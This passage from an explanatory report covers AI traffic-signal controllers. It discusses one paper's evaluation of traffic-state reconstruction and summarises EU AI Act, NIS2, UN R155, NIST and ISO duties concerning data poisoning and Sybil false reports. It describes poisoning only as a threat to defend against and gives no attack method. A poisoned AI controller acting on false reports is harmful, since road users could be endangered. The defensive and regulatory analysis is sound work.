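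*MDRC* (2026) instead reconstructs the traffic state after a detector has found a problem. The paper tests the method on an hour of real roadside measurements with half the detector channels switched off, and connects it to a commercial signal controller. However, a disabled channel is easy to recognise, so this part of the evaluation provides little evidence of how the method handles false reports that no detector has flagged.

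### Legal duties and guidance in October 2026

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act names data poisoning and requires high-risk AI systems to include, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attempts to manipulate their training data. For systems that keep learning in service, developers must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic.

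A signal controller is a safety component if it performs a safety function or if its failure endangers people or property. A controller that only divides up green time, with separate hardware to prevent conflicting green lights, might not qualify. An operator should determine whether the controller qualifies before buying the system.

These duties do not apply yet. The original date for the systems in Annex III was August 2, 2026, but an amending law took effect on July 27. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates for high-risk systems are December 2, 2027 for those listed in Annex III and August 2, 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers.

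Other cybersecurity duties already apply. The EU's NIS2 Directive, through each country's national law, covers operators of intelligent transport systems and many road authorities that control traffic. These organisations must manage cybersecurity risks and send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. UN Regulation No. 155, which has applied to all new vehicles in the EU since July 2024, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity throughout a vehicle's life, and its list of threats includes Sybil attacks. Because the regulation covers only vehicles, compliance doesn't make it safe for a city to train its traffic controller on the messages they send.

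Guidance from NIST, the US standards institute, and from ISO is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) classifies poisoning attacks and possible defences. ISO/SAE 21434 (2021) covers cybersecurity engineering for vehicles, and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) covers how an organisation manages its AI systems. None of these documents specifies how many false reports a traffic controller must withstand, so a city that buys one needs to put that number and an acceptance test in the contract.
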